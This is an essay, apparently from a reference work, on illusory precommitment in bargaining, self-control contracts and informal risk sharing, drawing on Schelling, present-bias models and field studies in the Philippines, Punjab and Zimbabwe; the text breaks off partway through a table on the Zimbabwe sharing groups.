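# Illusory precommitment and its costs in bargaining and acausal reasoning

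## What makes a commitment binding, and how it can be only apparent

A commitment, or precommitment, is anything an agent does now that removes one of its later options or makes that option less attractive, so that it later chooses differently than it would have. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Odysseus, for example, wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Most commitments, such as vows, signed contracts, deposits and public announcements, are less restrictive than this. An illusory precommitment is one that the agent acts on as if it were binding, though the agent will abandon it in circumstances that may well arise. Economists encounter the problem in savings plans and public policy, and philosophers encounter it in puzzles about promises, prediction and chance. The mistake usually does harm,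 because the agent, or somebody who trusted the agent, has already acted on the commitment by the time it fails.

### Why an agent would restrict itself

A bargainer can gain by giving up options. The best-known explanation is in the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which says that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows how much the buyer values it, refusing to go higher achieves little. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would now be better off not buying. A seller who understands this can only accept $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling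 noted that if the buyer cannot make the bet evident to the seller, he has given up flexibility for nothing.

Promises work similarly. Few people would lend a corporation money or sign a contract with it if it couldn't be sued, though this "right" to be sued looks like a liability once someone sues. In Schelling's darker example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner and the prisoner would gladly promise silence, but they may find no way to make the promise binding. In a later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling wrote that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

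A commitment can also be meant to influence only the agent who makes it. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, describe a runner who, before a ten-mile training session, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. If the discomfort of running outweighs its benefit and the $1,000 together, she walks anyway and loses the money. They reserve the term "commitment device" for arrangements like this, which help people carry out plans they are likely to undermine themselves. The wider sense of commitment also covers Schelling's buyer, since a commitment can fail for the same reasons whether the agent meant it to influence a seller or a future self.

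### Commit, learn, act

The buyer and the runner go through the same three stages. The agent commits, learns something, and then either keeps the commitment or defects, which means doing something other than what it promised or resolved to do. It may learn the result of a coin toss, the other side's reply, or how strong a temptation feels up close. Economists call a judgement made before learning this *ex ante* and one made afterwards *ex post*.

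A plan can be the best one available ex ante and still look like a mistake ex post, even if nobody was foolish or unlucky. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this for governments in 1977. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) describes one of their examples. An uninhabited area is so prone to storms that nobody should settle there, given the cost of protecting it. The government would therefore like to rule out any help in advance. But once people have moved in, protecting them may be worth the money. Citizens can work this out beforehand, so they settle there and the government pays to protect them.

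The refusal was the right policy at the outset because it would have kept people away. By the time the government has to act, people have already decided where to live, so refusing can no longer have that benefit. The government's goal is still the welfare of its citizens, and nothing unexpected has happened. Patents raise the same difficulty. The prospect of a monopoly encourages invention, but once the invention exists, a government that considers only future effects sees mainly the harm the monopoly does.

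In other cases the agent's preferences change. People tend to show present bias, which means they give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence first whenever an opportunity to save comes close. A retirement fund with a stiff penalty for withdrawals could prevent this reversal, and so could a promise to a concerned friend, if the worker hates breaking promises enough.

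### The basic test

How much is enough? A commitment holds only if the cost of breaking it is at least the gain from breaking it, in every circumstance that may arise. Let *s* stand for a circumstance, C(*s*) for what the agent would lose by defecting in it, and G(*s*) for what the agent would gain. The condition is then

C(*s*) ≥ G(*s*) for every *s* that may arise.

C and G are measured as the agent weighs them at the moment of action, temptation included. C may consist of a fine, a lawsuit, shame or the loss of future business. For Odysseus at the mast, C was effectively infinite. For the house buyer, C is $5,000 and G stays below $4,000, so the commitment holds. A forfeit of $2,000 would have been too small, because the buyer could still have come out ahead by breaking the commitment at any price below $18,000. For the runner, C is $1,000 and G is the amount by which the drawbacks of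 running outweigh its benefits, as she feels them on the road.

Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless*, builds a model of contracts on the same comparison. In its main example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate, and the investor decides how much to lend. If the borrower defaults when the loan falls due, a court gives the investor the borrower's endowment, a fixed stock of assets. The borrower therefore repays only if the endowment is worth at least as much as the repayment. With Li's payoffs, the borrower would ideally offer 50% interest and attract a loan of 0.5. The repayment would then be 0.75, so the offer is credible only if the endowment is at least 0.75. A borrower known to have an endowment of 0.3125 can credibly offer no more than 25%, which attracts a loan of 0.25.

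Both C and G can change. C can shrink after the agent has committed. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house might find the third party to the bet and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. G can also be reduced, which is sometimes the easier way to make a commitment binding. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Whoever gives second can keep a million dollars by cheating. Schelling's remedy was to split the gift into many small instalments, so that neither person ever risks more than one instalment and each would lose the rest of the agreement by cheating.

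A commitment meant to influence other people also needs credibility, the degree to which they expect the agent to keep it. Li's main result is that when an investor cannot see borrowers' endowments, every borrower ends up with the payoff of the one with the smallest endowment, even if a borrower's own endowment is large enough to make the promise perfectly safe. This result assumes a standard restriction on what the investor may infer from an unexpected offer.

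Requiring a commitment to hold in "every circumstance" is demanding. The philosopher John Rawls set a similar standard for the imaginary parties who, in his theory of justice, agree on the principles of their society. Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, quotes Rawls's requirement that they be able to honor the agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case". Few everyday commitments would meet this standard. A contract that fails only in a war or an earthquake is imperfect, but it would be odd to call it illusory. The term fits when the agent had good reason to expect the circumstances in which the commitment fails.

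### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes nothing binds the agent, so C is zero and any gain from defecting is enough to make the agent defect. New Year's resolutions come close to this. Bryan and colleagues cite, as light evidence, a study that followed 3,000 people who made resolutions in 2007. In that study, 52% were confident of success and 12% followed through, so at least 40% were confident and failed.

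Philosophers disagree about whether a bare resolve has no force. Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, describes resolutions as intentions meant to defeat the contrary desires that a person expects to have. On his account, willpower works by keeping the person from reconsidering. Once the person does reconsider, the earlier resolve is just one consideration among many and may well be outweighed. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) develops the objection that a second resolve, not to reconsider the first, is as open to temptation as the first one was. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further than Holton and hold that rationality itself sometimes requires a person to stick to a plan against present preferences. Gauthier and McClennen accept that it can therefore be rational to carry out a plan that by then brings only harm, and critics object to this.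 In practice, the test above depends on whether a resolve changes what people do when temptation arrives, and the figures on resolutions suggest that it often does not.

A commitment can also fail because it binds the agent too weakly, which can be worse than having no commitment. The runner whose discomfort exceeds the penalty walks, as she would have without a contract, but also loses $1,000. A weak commitment can still be useful if the agent promises only what the commitment can support. The borrower with the small endowment gets a smaller loan at 25% and repays it. Agents fail when they promise more than the commitment can support, often because they have underestimated the temptation.

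Finally, a commitment may hold only while the agent stays ignorant. Rawls's parties choose their principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they will occupy. They cannot tell which departures from the agreement would benefit them until the veil lifts, when those who have done badly can see this clearly. Rawls called the resulting pressure the strains of commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that parties who accept principles they know they would struggle to follow are agreeing in bad faith. Better knowledge of one's own will-power does not solve this problem, since the temptation comes from the facts and not from a lapse of self-control. An agent that decision theorists call updateless would solve it, because it still follows the policy that looked best before it learned the facts.

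### Bluffs and changes of mind

An agent with an illusory commitment may be sincere, unlike a bluffer, who announces a commitment knowing that he will not keep it. Schelling recognized that the two can be hard to distinguish. He described a buyer who feels firmly resolved not to raise his offer, but only because he is convinced that the seller will give in. If the seller does give in, the buyer can say afterwards that he was not fooling, but Schelling wondered whether such a buyer knows what he would have done otherwise. If he would have paid more, his commitment was illusory and nobody tested it. The difference matters because a bluffer can plan how to back down, while a sincere agent may stake more than it can bear to lose.

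Abandoning a plan is not always a failure of commitment. Holton says that someone who drops one restaurant for another because of a new desire is at worst fickle. He defines weakness of will as the *unreasonable* revision of a resolution in response to the desires it was supposed to defeat. A person who learns that a resolution rested on a false premise can give it up without weakness, as long as the new belief is not a rationalization produced by the temptation. Other people will find it hard to tell whether it is, and sometimes the person will too.

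The most useful question is therefore what the agent learned. A dieter who quits because a doctor has found the diet harmful has changed their mind, but if they quit because cake is delicious, the commitment has failed to withstand the very temptation it was meant to resist. Some cases fall in between. Holton imagines somebody who resolves, out of curiosity, to go two days without water and is desperately thirsty after one. The resolution did not bind, because thirst is just what it had to withstand, but drinking is plainly sensible. Bryan and colleagues make a related point about the runner, who may know more about how hard running is when she is on the road than she did at home. Calling a commitment illusory therefore means that it would not hold, and leaves open whether the agent ought to have kept it.

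### What a failed commitment can cost

The losses take five forms, and a single failure may involve several of them.

- Sacrifices already made. Some plans repay their early costs only if the agent finishes them. The philosopher John Broome's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is the biblical Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice his son and might turn back at the foot of the mountain. That would be worse than never having left home, because he has already damaged his son's trust.
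- Penalties paid. The runner's $1,000 is the simplest case. It is a loss to her, though her friend gains the same amount.
- Benefits never received. When other people foresee the failure, they withhold what a firm commitment would have earned. In Li's example the borrower with an endowment of 0.3125 makes a profit of 0.1875, against 0.25 for a borrower whose promise is fully credible.
- Losses to those who relied on the promise. Suppose an investor mistook that same borrower for a safe one and lent 0.5 at 50%. The investor's full cost, in Li's model, would be 0.625. The borrower would default and the court would recover 0.3125, exactly half.
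- Lost credibility. A concession, Schelling warned, may "mark a prior commitment as a fraud" and make the other side skeptical of the next one. An agent in retreat therefore looks for an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side will accept. Without one, it may find that nobody believes its later promises, including those it would have kept.

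## Savings and health contracts that people buy and then break

Some people try to hold themselves to a plan by arranging to lose money if they break it. They open savings accounts that charge them for missed deposits, bet money on losing weight, or pay a doctor in advance so that skipping the visit wastes the fee. In many studies, most of the buyers defaulted. Failure is easier to measure here than in most other kinds of commitment, because banks and clinics record who signed, how much each person put at risk and who defaulted.

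### How people choose penalties that are too small

The usual explanation starts from present bias. In a model the economist David Laibson popularized in 1997, a person deciding what to do now multiplies the value of everything later by a number called beta (β). A β of 1 means no bias. With a β of 0.5, a benefit worth 100 next month counts for 50 today. A week before the decision, the same person would weigh the costs and benefits evenly, since both still lie in the future. She therefore makes plans she will not want to carry out when the time comes.

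Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin added a second number, β̂ ("beta-hat"), for the β that the person *expects* to have. If β̂ equals β, she is fully sophisticated. If β̂ is 1, she is fully naive and expects no self-control problem. If β̂ is between β and 1, she is partially naive and knows that she has a problem but underestimates it. A fully naive person sees no reason to buy a commitment, while a partially naive person may buy one that is too weak.

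Suppose a task costs 90 on the day and brings 100 later. Anyone planning ahead wants to do it, for a gain of 10. But on the day, a person with a β of 0.365 values the later benefit at only 36.5, so she will do the task only if she faces an immediate penalty of at least 53.5 for skipping it. If she believes her β is 0.795, she expects to value the benefit at 79.5 and concludes that a penalty of 10.5 will be enough. She signs a contract for that amount, skips the task and pays the penalty. Without the contract, she would still have skipped the task but would not have lost the 10.5.

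The outcome for this person depends on what she believes about herself:

| β she expects (true β: 0.365) | Penalty she chooses | Does she do the task? | Gain or loss, judged ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 0 | No | 0 |
| 0.795 | 10.5 | No | −10.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | No | −40 |
| 0.37 | 53 | No | −53 |
| 0.365 | 53.5 | Yes | +10 |

She does worst when her belief is almost right. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009), in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, proved a general version of this result. Someone who is sure of her own β̂ picks the smallest penalty she thinks will work. If she is even slightly too optimistic, that penalty is too small. As her belief gets closer to the truth, she picks a larger penalty that still fails, so her losses grow until she gets her β exactly right. One of their examples is a soccer fan who buys a small bag of potato chips to limit himself, then drives to the supermarket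 for more at half time. He eats the chips anyway and also misses the start of the second half.

Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that the result depends on some strong assumptions. If penalties come only in large steps, a nearly sophisticated person may have to choose one that is big enough. In the example above, a contract that offered only a penalty of 60 would work for everyone who signed it. If the behavior can vary by degree, a penalty that is too small can still do some good, because a person who meant to quit smoking may at least smoke less. A person who gives enough weight to the possibility that her β is 0.365 will also choose the larger penalty to be safe. Under the theory, the people harmed most are therefore those who are confident but slightly wrong about their β and who face a task that they either do or don't do.

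Suppose there is some chance that illness will make the task impossible and that the penalty will still be due. A sophisticated person needs a penalty of 53.5 to gain 10, so she should sign only if the chance of illness is below about 16%. A person who thinks that 10.5 is enough would sign at any risk up to about 49%. At a risk of 25%, only the person who misjudges herself would sign. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, derives the same pattern in a model of saving. Among people who know that they cannot save unaided, those who most underestimate their bias are the most likely to buy a commitment. If the theory is right, these contracts tend to attract the people who are least likely to benefit from them.

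### A savings account with a self-chosen penalty

John tested the idea in 2012 with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Her team surveyed 913 people in low-income areas, nearly all of them women who managed the household budget and had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. The bank's marketers helped people draw up a savings plan and offered each of them an ordinary account containing a gift of 100 pesos (about $2.40). John randomly assigned half of the sample to also be offered an account that made the plan binding. Clients who took this account promised to deposit a fixed amount every week or two and chose their own penalty, subject to a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal. Anyone who fell three deposits behind lost the penalty to charity and got back whatever was left.

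Of the 423 people who received this offer, 114 (27%) opened the account, and 63 of those (55%) defaulted. They typically lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage or more. The offer still raised average savings. By the date on which people had planned to spend the money, those offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos more at the bank than the control group, which had saved 27. The 429-peso gain is net of penalties and includes everyone who turned the account down. The average rose despite the high default rate because the 51 clients who kept to their plans reached goals of between 950 and 7,150 pesos.

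John's best evidence against bad luck as the explanation for the defaults is their timing. A child's illness or a business failure can make someone default on a sensible contract, but such random misfortune should knock out a roughly constant share of the remaining savers each week. Instead, 35 of the 63 defaulters, or 31% of all clients, never made another deposit after the opening one. Eight managed one more, and only ten lasted beyond five. In a later survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of 0.028 per person per week, about a tenth of the rate needed for bad luck to explain the defaults. A tropical storm hit the region in December, but 41 accounts were already in default by then.

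Four in five clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed, which also suggests they were making a mistake. John argues that if clients had been realistic about how uncertain their self-control was, few would have signed, and those who did would have chosen larger penalties and rarely defaulted.

John's evidence that the mistake was specifically about present bias is weaker. She classed people as present-biased if they demanded more to wait a month starting now than to wait a month starting later. She measured their self-knowledge by asking how tempted they would be to use up a set of restaurant vouchers early. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were the most likely to sign up and default, while those who reported a lot tended not to sign up. This fits the theory well, but only 22% of the defaulters were classed as present-biased, against 17% of the whole sample. John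 thinks the test misses many cases. Clients with little say over household spending also defaulted more often. Some of them may have underestimated how much their families would object to setting money aside each week, which could lead to default in much the same way as underestimating their own impatience.

Some clients learned from the experience. When the bank invited them to order the account again, about two-thirds of the successful clients did so, compared with 29% of the defaulters.

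### Doctor visits paid for in advance

A weak contract can also produce no benefit on average. Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, studied about 1,700 adults in four villages in Punjab, India, who had high blood pressure or were at high risk of it. High blood pressure causes few day-to-day symptoms, so it is easy to put off seeing a doctor. A private provider held a weekly clinic in each village, charging 30 rupees a visit, and the researchers encouraged everyone to go three times in six months.

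Under the "fixed" contract, patients paid 135 rupees at the start. This covered the fees for the three visits plus an extra 45 rupees, which they would get back in installments of 15 at each visit. A visit therefore paid the patient 15 rupees on the day instead of costing 30. A "personalized" contract let patients choose the extra amount, which could be zero. Other people received no contract, and half of each group also got half-price visits.

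About 14% of people bought either contract at full price. With the discount, 26% bought the fixed contract and 39% the personalized one. At full price, 9.5% of people offered the fixed contract and 9.9% of those offered the personalized one saw the doctor at least once, compared with 8.9% of people without a contract, but these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Between 62% and 77% of buyers, depending on the contract, never attended. Blood pressure and weight did not improve either.

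More than 80% of people who bought personalized contracts added nothing to the prepaid fees, as partially naive people might. Bai and colleagues fitted a model of present bias to data on purchases and visits, and estimated an average β of 0.365 and an average β̂ of 0.795, the values used in the worked example above. Few individuals resemble these averages. In the model, about 40% of people have a β of zero, so no future benefit could persuade them to make a visit on the day, while 15% have no present bias.

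Bai and colleagues concede that their average β of 0.365 is "arguably too low". Their model uses only present bias to explain why so many people paid and never came, but other causes are possible. In the final survey, 12% of buyers mentioned persuasion or social pressure as a reason for signing, and the survey team's visit may have made high blood pressure seem urgent for a few days. The researchers could rule out some other explanations more firmly, because buyers had to pass a comprehension check, most people lived less than a kilometer from the clinic, and a reminder at home two weeks before the contracts expired made no difference to attendance.

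### How often people keep such contracts

The failures in Mindanao and Punjab are fairly typical. John collected follow-through rates, the share of people who kept a commitment they had made, from earlier studies. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered Philippine bank clients an account that locked up their savings until they reached a goal. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) had Philippine smokers deposit money they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied American gym members who paid a flat fee, and Nicholas Burger and John Lynham (2010) studied people who had placed commercial bets on their own weight loss.

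Other studies had more success. Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor (2015) let employees stake money on regular gym visits, and Frank Schilbach offered workers in India payments that depended on staying sober. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) let students set their own essay deadlines. Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) let data-entry workers in India set daily output targets.

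| Study | What the person had to do | Take-up | Follow-through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | Reach a savings goal within a year | 28% | 10% | Savings stay frozen |
| DellaVigna and Malmendier | Use a monthly gym membership enough to beat paying by the visit | Members only | Under 20% | About $600 per membership |
| Burger and Lynham | Win a bet on losing weight | Bettors only | 20% | $143 on average |
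| Bai and colleagues | Attend at least one prepaid doctor visit | 14–39% | 23–38% | Prepaid fees and any extra stake |
| Giné and colleagues | Pass a nicotine test after six months | 11% | 34% | Savings lost |
| John | Complete a plan of regular deposits | 27% | 45% | 150–300 pesos |
| Royer and colleagues | Never go 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Schilbach | Pass a test for alcohol | 32–49% | 63% | 30–60 rupees a day |
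| Kaur and colleagues | Meet a daily output target | 36% | 97% | Half the day's earnings |
| Ariely and Wertenbroch | Hand in essays by self-set deadlines | 68% | 100% | 1% of the grade per day late |

These rates are not strictly comparable, because quitting smoking is much harder than attending one appointment. A gym membership is also an imperfect example of a commitment, since someone without a self-control problem might buy one expecting to go often. A person who breaks a contract may still have gained from trying. Giné and colleagues found that offering the smoking contract raised the share of people who quit by three percentage points, although 66% of those who signed failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos.

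Averages can hide these failures. Ashraf and colleagues' savings account, often cited as a success for commitment devices, increased savings by 81% on average, but half of its clients never made a deposit after the first one. Of the 62 clients who set a target amount, six reached it within a year.

### Whether buyers wanted what they bought

Partial naivete assumes that people buy these contracts to control themselves but misjudge how much control they need. An experiment at a gym in the American Midwest casts doubt on that motive. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) asked 1,248 members to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the only good reason to take it is to put pressure on oneself. Forty-nine percent took it, compared with 64% when the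 threshold was eight visits and 32% when it was 16.

The researchers also offered most members the reverse, $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold. Nearly half of those who had taken a contract to go more often also took the contract to go less often at the same threshold, though no one can sensibly want both. People who expected to make many visits rated their chances high under one contract and low under the other, so confusion between the two offers does not explain the result. Inattention does not explain it either, since fewer than 4% failed an attention check.

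Carrera and colleagues attribute the pattern to noisy choice. People find unfamiliar contracts hard to value, and some may like saying yes or feel that they should. Such errors inflate demand when few people want the contract. If 5% of people want it and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will buy it. This could explain a good part of the demand that researchers had taken as proof that people recognize their own weakness. Take-up of the gym contracts was also nearly unrelated to separate measures of present bias.

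These results do not show that partial naivete is rare. Without any incentive, the members expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times. They would pay more for a small reward per visit than they expected to earn from it, which suggests they valued the extra motivation to go. The researchers used these answers and actual attendance, but not the contract choices, to estimate an average β of 0.55 and an average perceived β of 0.84. In the worked example, a person with these values would need a penalty of 35 but choose one of 6.

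Some members in the experiment also saw a graph of their own past visits, estimated their weekly average, and read that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. Their forecasts became more realistic, and fewer of them wanted a contract to go more often. Both explanations predict this drop in demand, even though people who recognize a problem might be expected to want more help with it. A person who sees that she may well miss the target also sees that she may well lose the $80, and John's model likewise implies that better-informed people avoid weak contracts. The evidence for noise comes instead from the large number of people who accepted contradictory contracts.

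This problem probably affects the Philippine study less than the gym study, because the gym members were giving up money they did not yet have, whereas the Philippine savers had to deposit their own money a week after signing. Forty-five of the 159 people who signed did not make that deposit, and John did not count them as clients. Those who did also scored somewhat higher on a reasoning test, which makes it less likely that marketers had misled them. Still, clients who stopped right after the opening deposit may have agreed out of politeness. The Punjab estimates are more vulnerable to this problem, because Bai and colleagues inferred how people saw their own self-control from the contracts they bought. Partial naivete probably explains some of the broken contracts and careless or polite buying explains others, but the existing data do not show how many.

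### Who gained and who lost

The losers are easiest to identify in the Philippines. For 31 of the 63 defaulters, the penalty took everything they had put into the account. They lost about a day's wages and got nothing in return. The 51 successful clients reached their goals, and people who received the offer were more likely to pay for their planned expense without borrowing. John calculates that if each successful client gained more than 223 pesos, about 8% of their average goal, they could in principle have compensated all the defaulters. They may well have gained that much, but nobody arranged the compensation, and the penalties went to charity.

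In Punjab, the health provider kept the money. Bai and colleagues calculate that each visit by the fixed-contract group would have to be worth 115 rupees to cover what the group paid, including the fees and stakes that people forfeited. The ordinary price of a visit was 30 rupees. A visit might be worth 115 rupees, since people in the area typically spent 150 on a visit for treatment. But nearly as many people attended without a contract, so the contracts can account for few of the visits.

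The gym contracts did increase attendance. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit contract made about three and a half to four extra visits over the four weeks, whether or not they had wanted it, but 35% of the people who chose it missed the target. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average person who took a contract was $8 to $19 worse off, depending on the visit threshold, after counting the health benefits of exercise. Paying every member per visit would have produced the same increase in attendance more efficiently. In Punjab, half-price visits raised attendance to 14.5% without any contract, and adding a contract to the discount did not raise it further.

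Whether a weaker commitment is better than none depends on what happens to people who break it. John also tested an account that blocked withdrawals until a chosen date or amount but had no penalty, and 42% of those offered it signed up. It increased savings by 148 pesos on average, about a third as much as the account with the penalty. 79% of clients never added to their opening deposit. Those who had chosen a date got their money back when it arrived, so they lost almost nothing by failing. Those who had chosen an amount could have their savings locked up indefinitely. The account still did less harm than the one with the penalty to people who had misjudged themselves.

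### What the successful contracts did differently

Kaur and colleagues' data-entry workers met their targets 97% of the time. On days when they missed a target they had chosen, they earned half as much for the work they had done. The researchers set that penalty, so no worker could choose one that was too small. The workers did choose their own targets, and they chose cautiously. Branch and Mosenkis suggest in *Do You Know Your Future Self?* that the workers used the contracts to stop themselves from going home early, rather than to produce more than they ever had. The penalty was therefore large compared with the temptation it had to overcome, as a binding commitment requires. The students who met their essay deadlines faced only a tiny penalty, but they had to write the essays anyway.

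The workers also had practice. Carrera and colleagues note that contract choices in Kaur's study matched workers' self-control problems only after the workers had tried the contracts repeatedly. Their early choices seem to have contained a good deal of error. Bai and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that people should experience incentives of different sizes before being asked to commit, so that they can find out how strong an incentive they need.

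Raising the penalties would be simpler, but it can backfire. In the worked example, a compulsory minimum of 60 would make the contract effective, but a minimum of 30 would still be too low to work and would increase the loss from failure from 10.5 to 30. John shows that this problem is general, and the minimum at the bank in her study may have been an example. Large penalties also hurt people who default through real misfortune and deter those who need only a small push. Bai and colleagues simulated stronger contracts in Punjab and found that tripling the refundable stake from 15 to 45 rupees a visit turned an average loss of about 5 rupees per person into a gain of about 8. The simulation is weak support for a policy, because the same model predicts that the original contract would double attendance, and attendance barely changed in the experiment.

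How much people learn from failure is also uncertain. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack 2025) offers a theory of why adults with decades of experience might still underestimate their present bias. In its model, a person remembers what he did but not the exact circumstances, and he never questions his flattering view of his own motives, so he attributes his lapses to something else. A smoker who keeps failing to quit may decide that smoking helps him concentrate. Over time he can learn to predict his smoking accurately, and so appear to know himself, but he will still mispredict how he would respond to a new incentive. A savings contract is such an incentive. The theory would explain why workers did well with targets they faced every day, while people often misjudge an unfamiliar account. Heidhues and colleagues say that nobody has tested this directly, although they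 cite a study of payday borrowers who misjudged how they would respond to changed incentives.

People may get most of their useful commitments without choosing them. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) points out that private institutions impose many constraints that help people with self-control problems, but do not advertise them. For example, firms seldom let employees produce as much or as little as they like for a fixed rate per item, and bosses press their staff for results much as teachers do. Partial naivete could explain the lack of advertising. A customer who thinks she needs a penalty of 10.5 has little reason to prefer a firm that offers a penalty of 53.5, even if only the larger penalty would work.

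## Agreements to share luck, made before anyone knows who is lucky

Two people with uncertain incomes can agree that whoever does well will share with whoever does badly. Farmers make such agreements when they promise to help neighbors whose crops fail, and so do colleagues who buy lottery tickets together. Both sides want the agreement while neither knows who will be lucky. Afterwards, the lucky one would be richer if he didn't share. He now knows which side of the bargain he is on, as Rawls's parties do once the veil of ignorance lifts, and he would be tempted to break the agreement even if he had perfect self-control.

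### News that comes too early

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that information can prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while his neighbor's land does the opposite. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's utility, a measure of how well off he is, equals the square root of the number of sacks he ends up with, so the first few sacks matter much more to him than the last few.

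Before they know the weather, the farmers can trade half of one harvest for half of the other. Each then gets 50 sacks whatever the weather, for a utility of 7.07. If a forecaster announces the weather before they trade, the farmer who expects a good harvest has no reason to trade. He ends up with a utility of 10 and his neighbor with 0, so each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is 5. A guaranteed 25 sacks would also give a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as many as 25 of his 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet until they had traded.

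Hirshleifer drew the same conclusion for a whole community of risk-averse people, who would pay an informed outsider to stay silent until trading was over. Economists now call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect. He added that a forecast can help people invest better. If the farmers could use it to choose a more suitable crop, they would have to weigh that gain against the lost insurance.

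In Hirshleifer's model, news that comes after the trade does no such harm, because markets are perfect and nobody backs out. But real neighbors can back out, and if the farmer with the good harvest keeps all of it, his partner is no better protected than if the forecaster had spoken before they agreed to share.

### Sharing that nobody enforces

*Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Narayana Kocherlakota, 1996) and *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ethan Ligon, Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall, 2002) study how well people can share risk when no court will enforce their agreement. In the basic model, the only punishment for keeping one's winnings is that the sharing stops.

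Suppose that in each period chance gives 100 to one of two people and nothing to the other, and that utility is again the square root of income. Equal sharing gives each person a utility of 7.07 every period, while going alone gives each an average of 5. A winner who keeps everything gets 10 today instead of 7.07, a gain of 2.93. In a single round he loses nothing by doing this, so the agreement always fails between two selfish people.

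If they expect to meet again, the winner also loses 2.07 in each later period. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight he gives to the next period's utility relative to today's. It is lower if he is impatient or if the relationship may soon end. He shares only if

2.07 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.93,

which requires a δ of at least about 0.586. With a lower δ, two people who rely on a promise to split everything equally have an illusory commitment, and it fails the first time either of them wins.

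They can avoid this by promising less. Charness and Genicot (2008), in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, set out the condition that a partial transfer has to meet. Applied to this example, it gives the following limits:

| Discount factor | Most that a winner will hand over | Average utility per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single round) | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.98 |
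| 0.4 | 22.1 | 6.76 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 7.00 |
| 0.586 or more | 50 | 7.07 |

With a δ of 0.5, a winner who hands over 36 gives up 2 units of utility today and keeps an arrangement worth 2 extra units in every later period, which is just enough to make him stay. The pair get almost the full benefit of equal sharing. If they had insisted that the winner hand over 50, the agreement would have collapsed and left each of them with an average of 5 units per period.

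Real villages fit this theory only in part. Broer (2015), in *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, points out that households are typically tempted to leave when they have just had good luck. In groups as large as a village, the theory then predicts lopsided swings in consumption that the data do not show. Broer instead lets households in the model leave with some of their neighbors, which results in much smaller groups. Ligon and Schechter, in *Structural Experimentation to Distinguish between Models of Risk Sharing with Frictions*, ran games in rural Paraguay and found that people in most villages behaved as if the main obstacle to sharing was hidden information about one another's investments. The ability to walk away explained behavior better in other villages, and no single model explained it everywhere.

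### Sharing groups in Zimbabwe

Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell whether people share because they fear punishment or because they care about each other. Barr's *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (2003) reported an experiment in 23 Zimbabwean villages that separated some of these motives. Barr and Genicot developed the analysis in *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (2008).

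On the first day, each villager chose one of six gambles and played it alone by guessing which of a researcher's hands held a blue counter. The safest gamble always paid 100 Zimbabwean dollars, and the riskiest paid 400 or nothing, at a time when a day of casual labor paid about 200. Riskier gambles generally paid more on average. The villagers then learned that they would play again the next day. In 20 of the villages, they had about 24 hours to form groups of any size that would divide the second day's winnings equally.

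The rules for leaving a group differed between villages. In eight villages, members could not leave. In six, they could leave secretly after seeing the result of their own gamble, keeping their winnings and giving up their share of everyone else's. In another six, they could leave at that point, but only by raising a hand in front of the whole meeting.

| Rule | People | Joined a group | Winners who left | Chose one of the two riskiest gambles |
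|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaving | 216 | 69% | – | Over 25% |
| Secret leaving | 157 | 41% | 7 of 32 | 10–13% |
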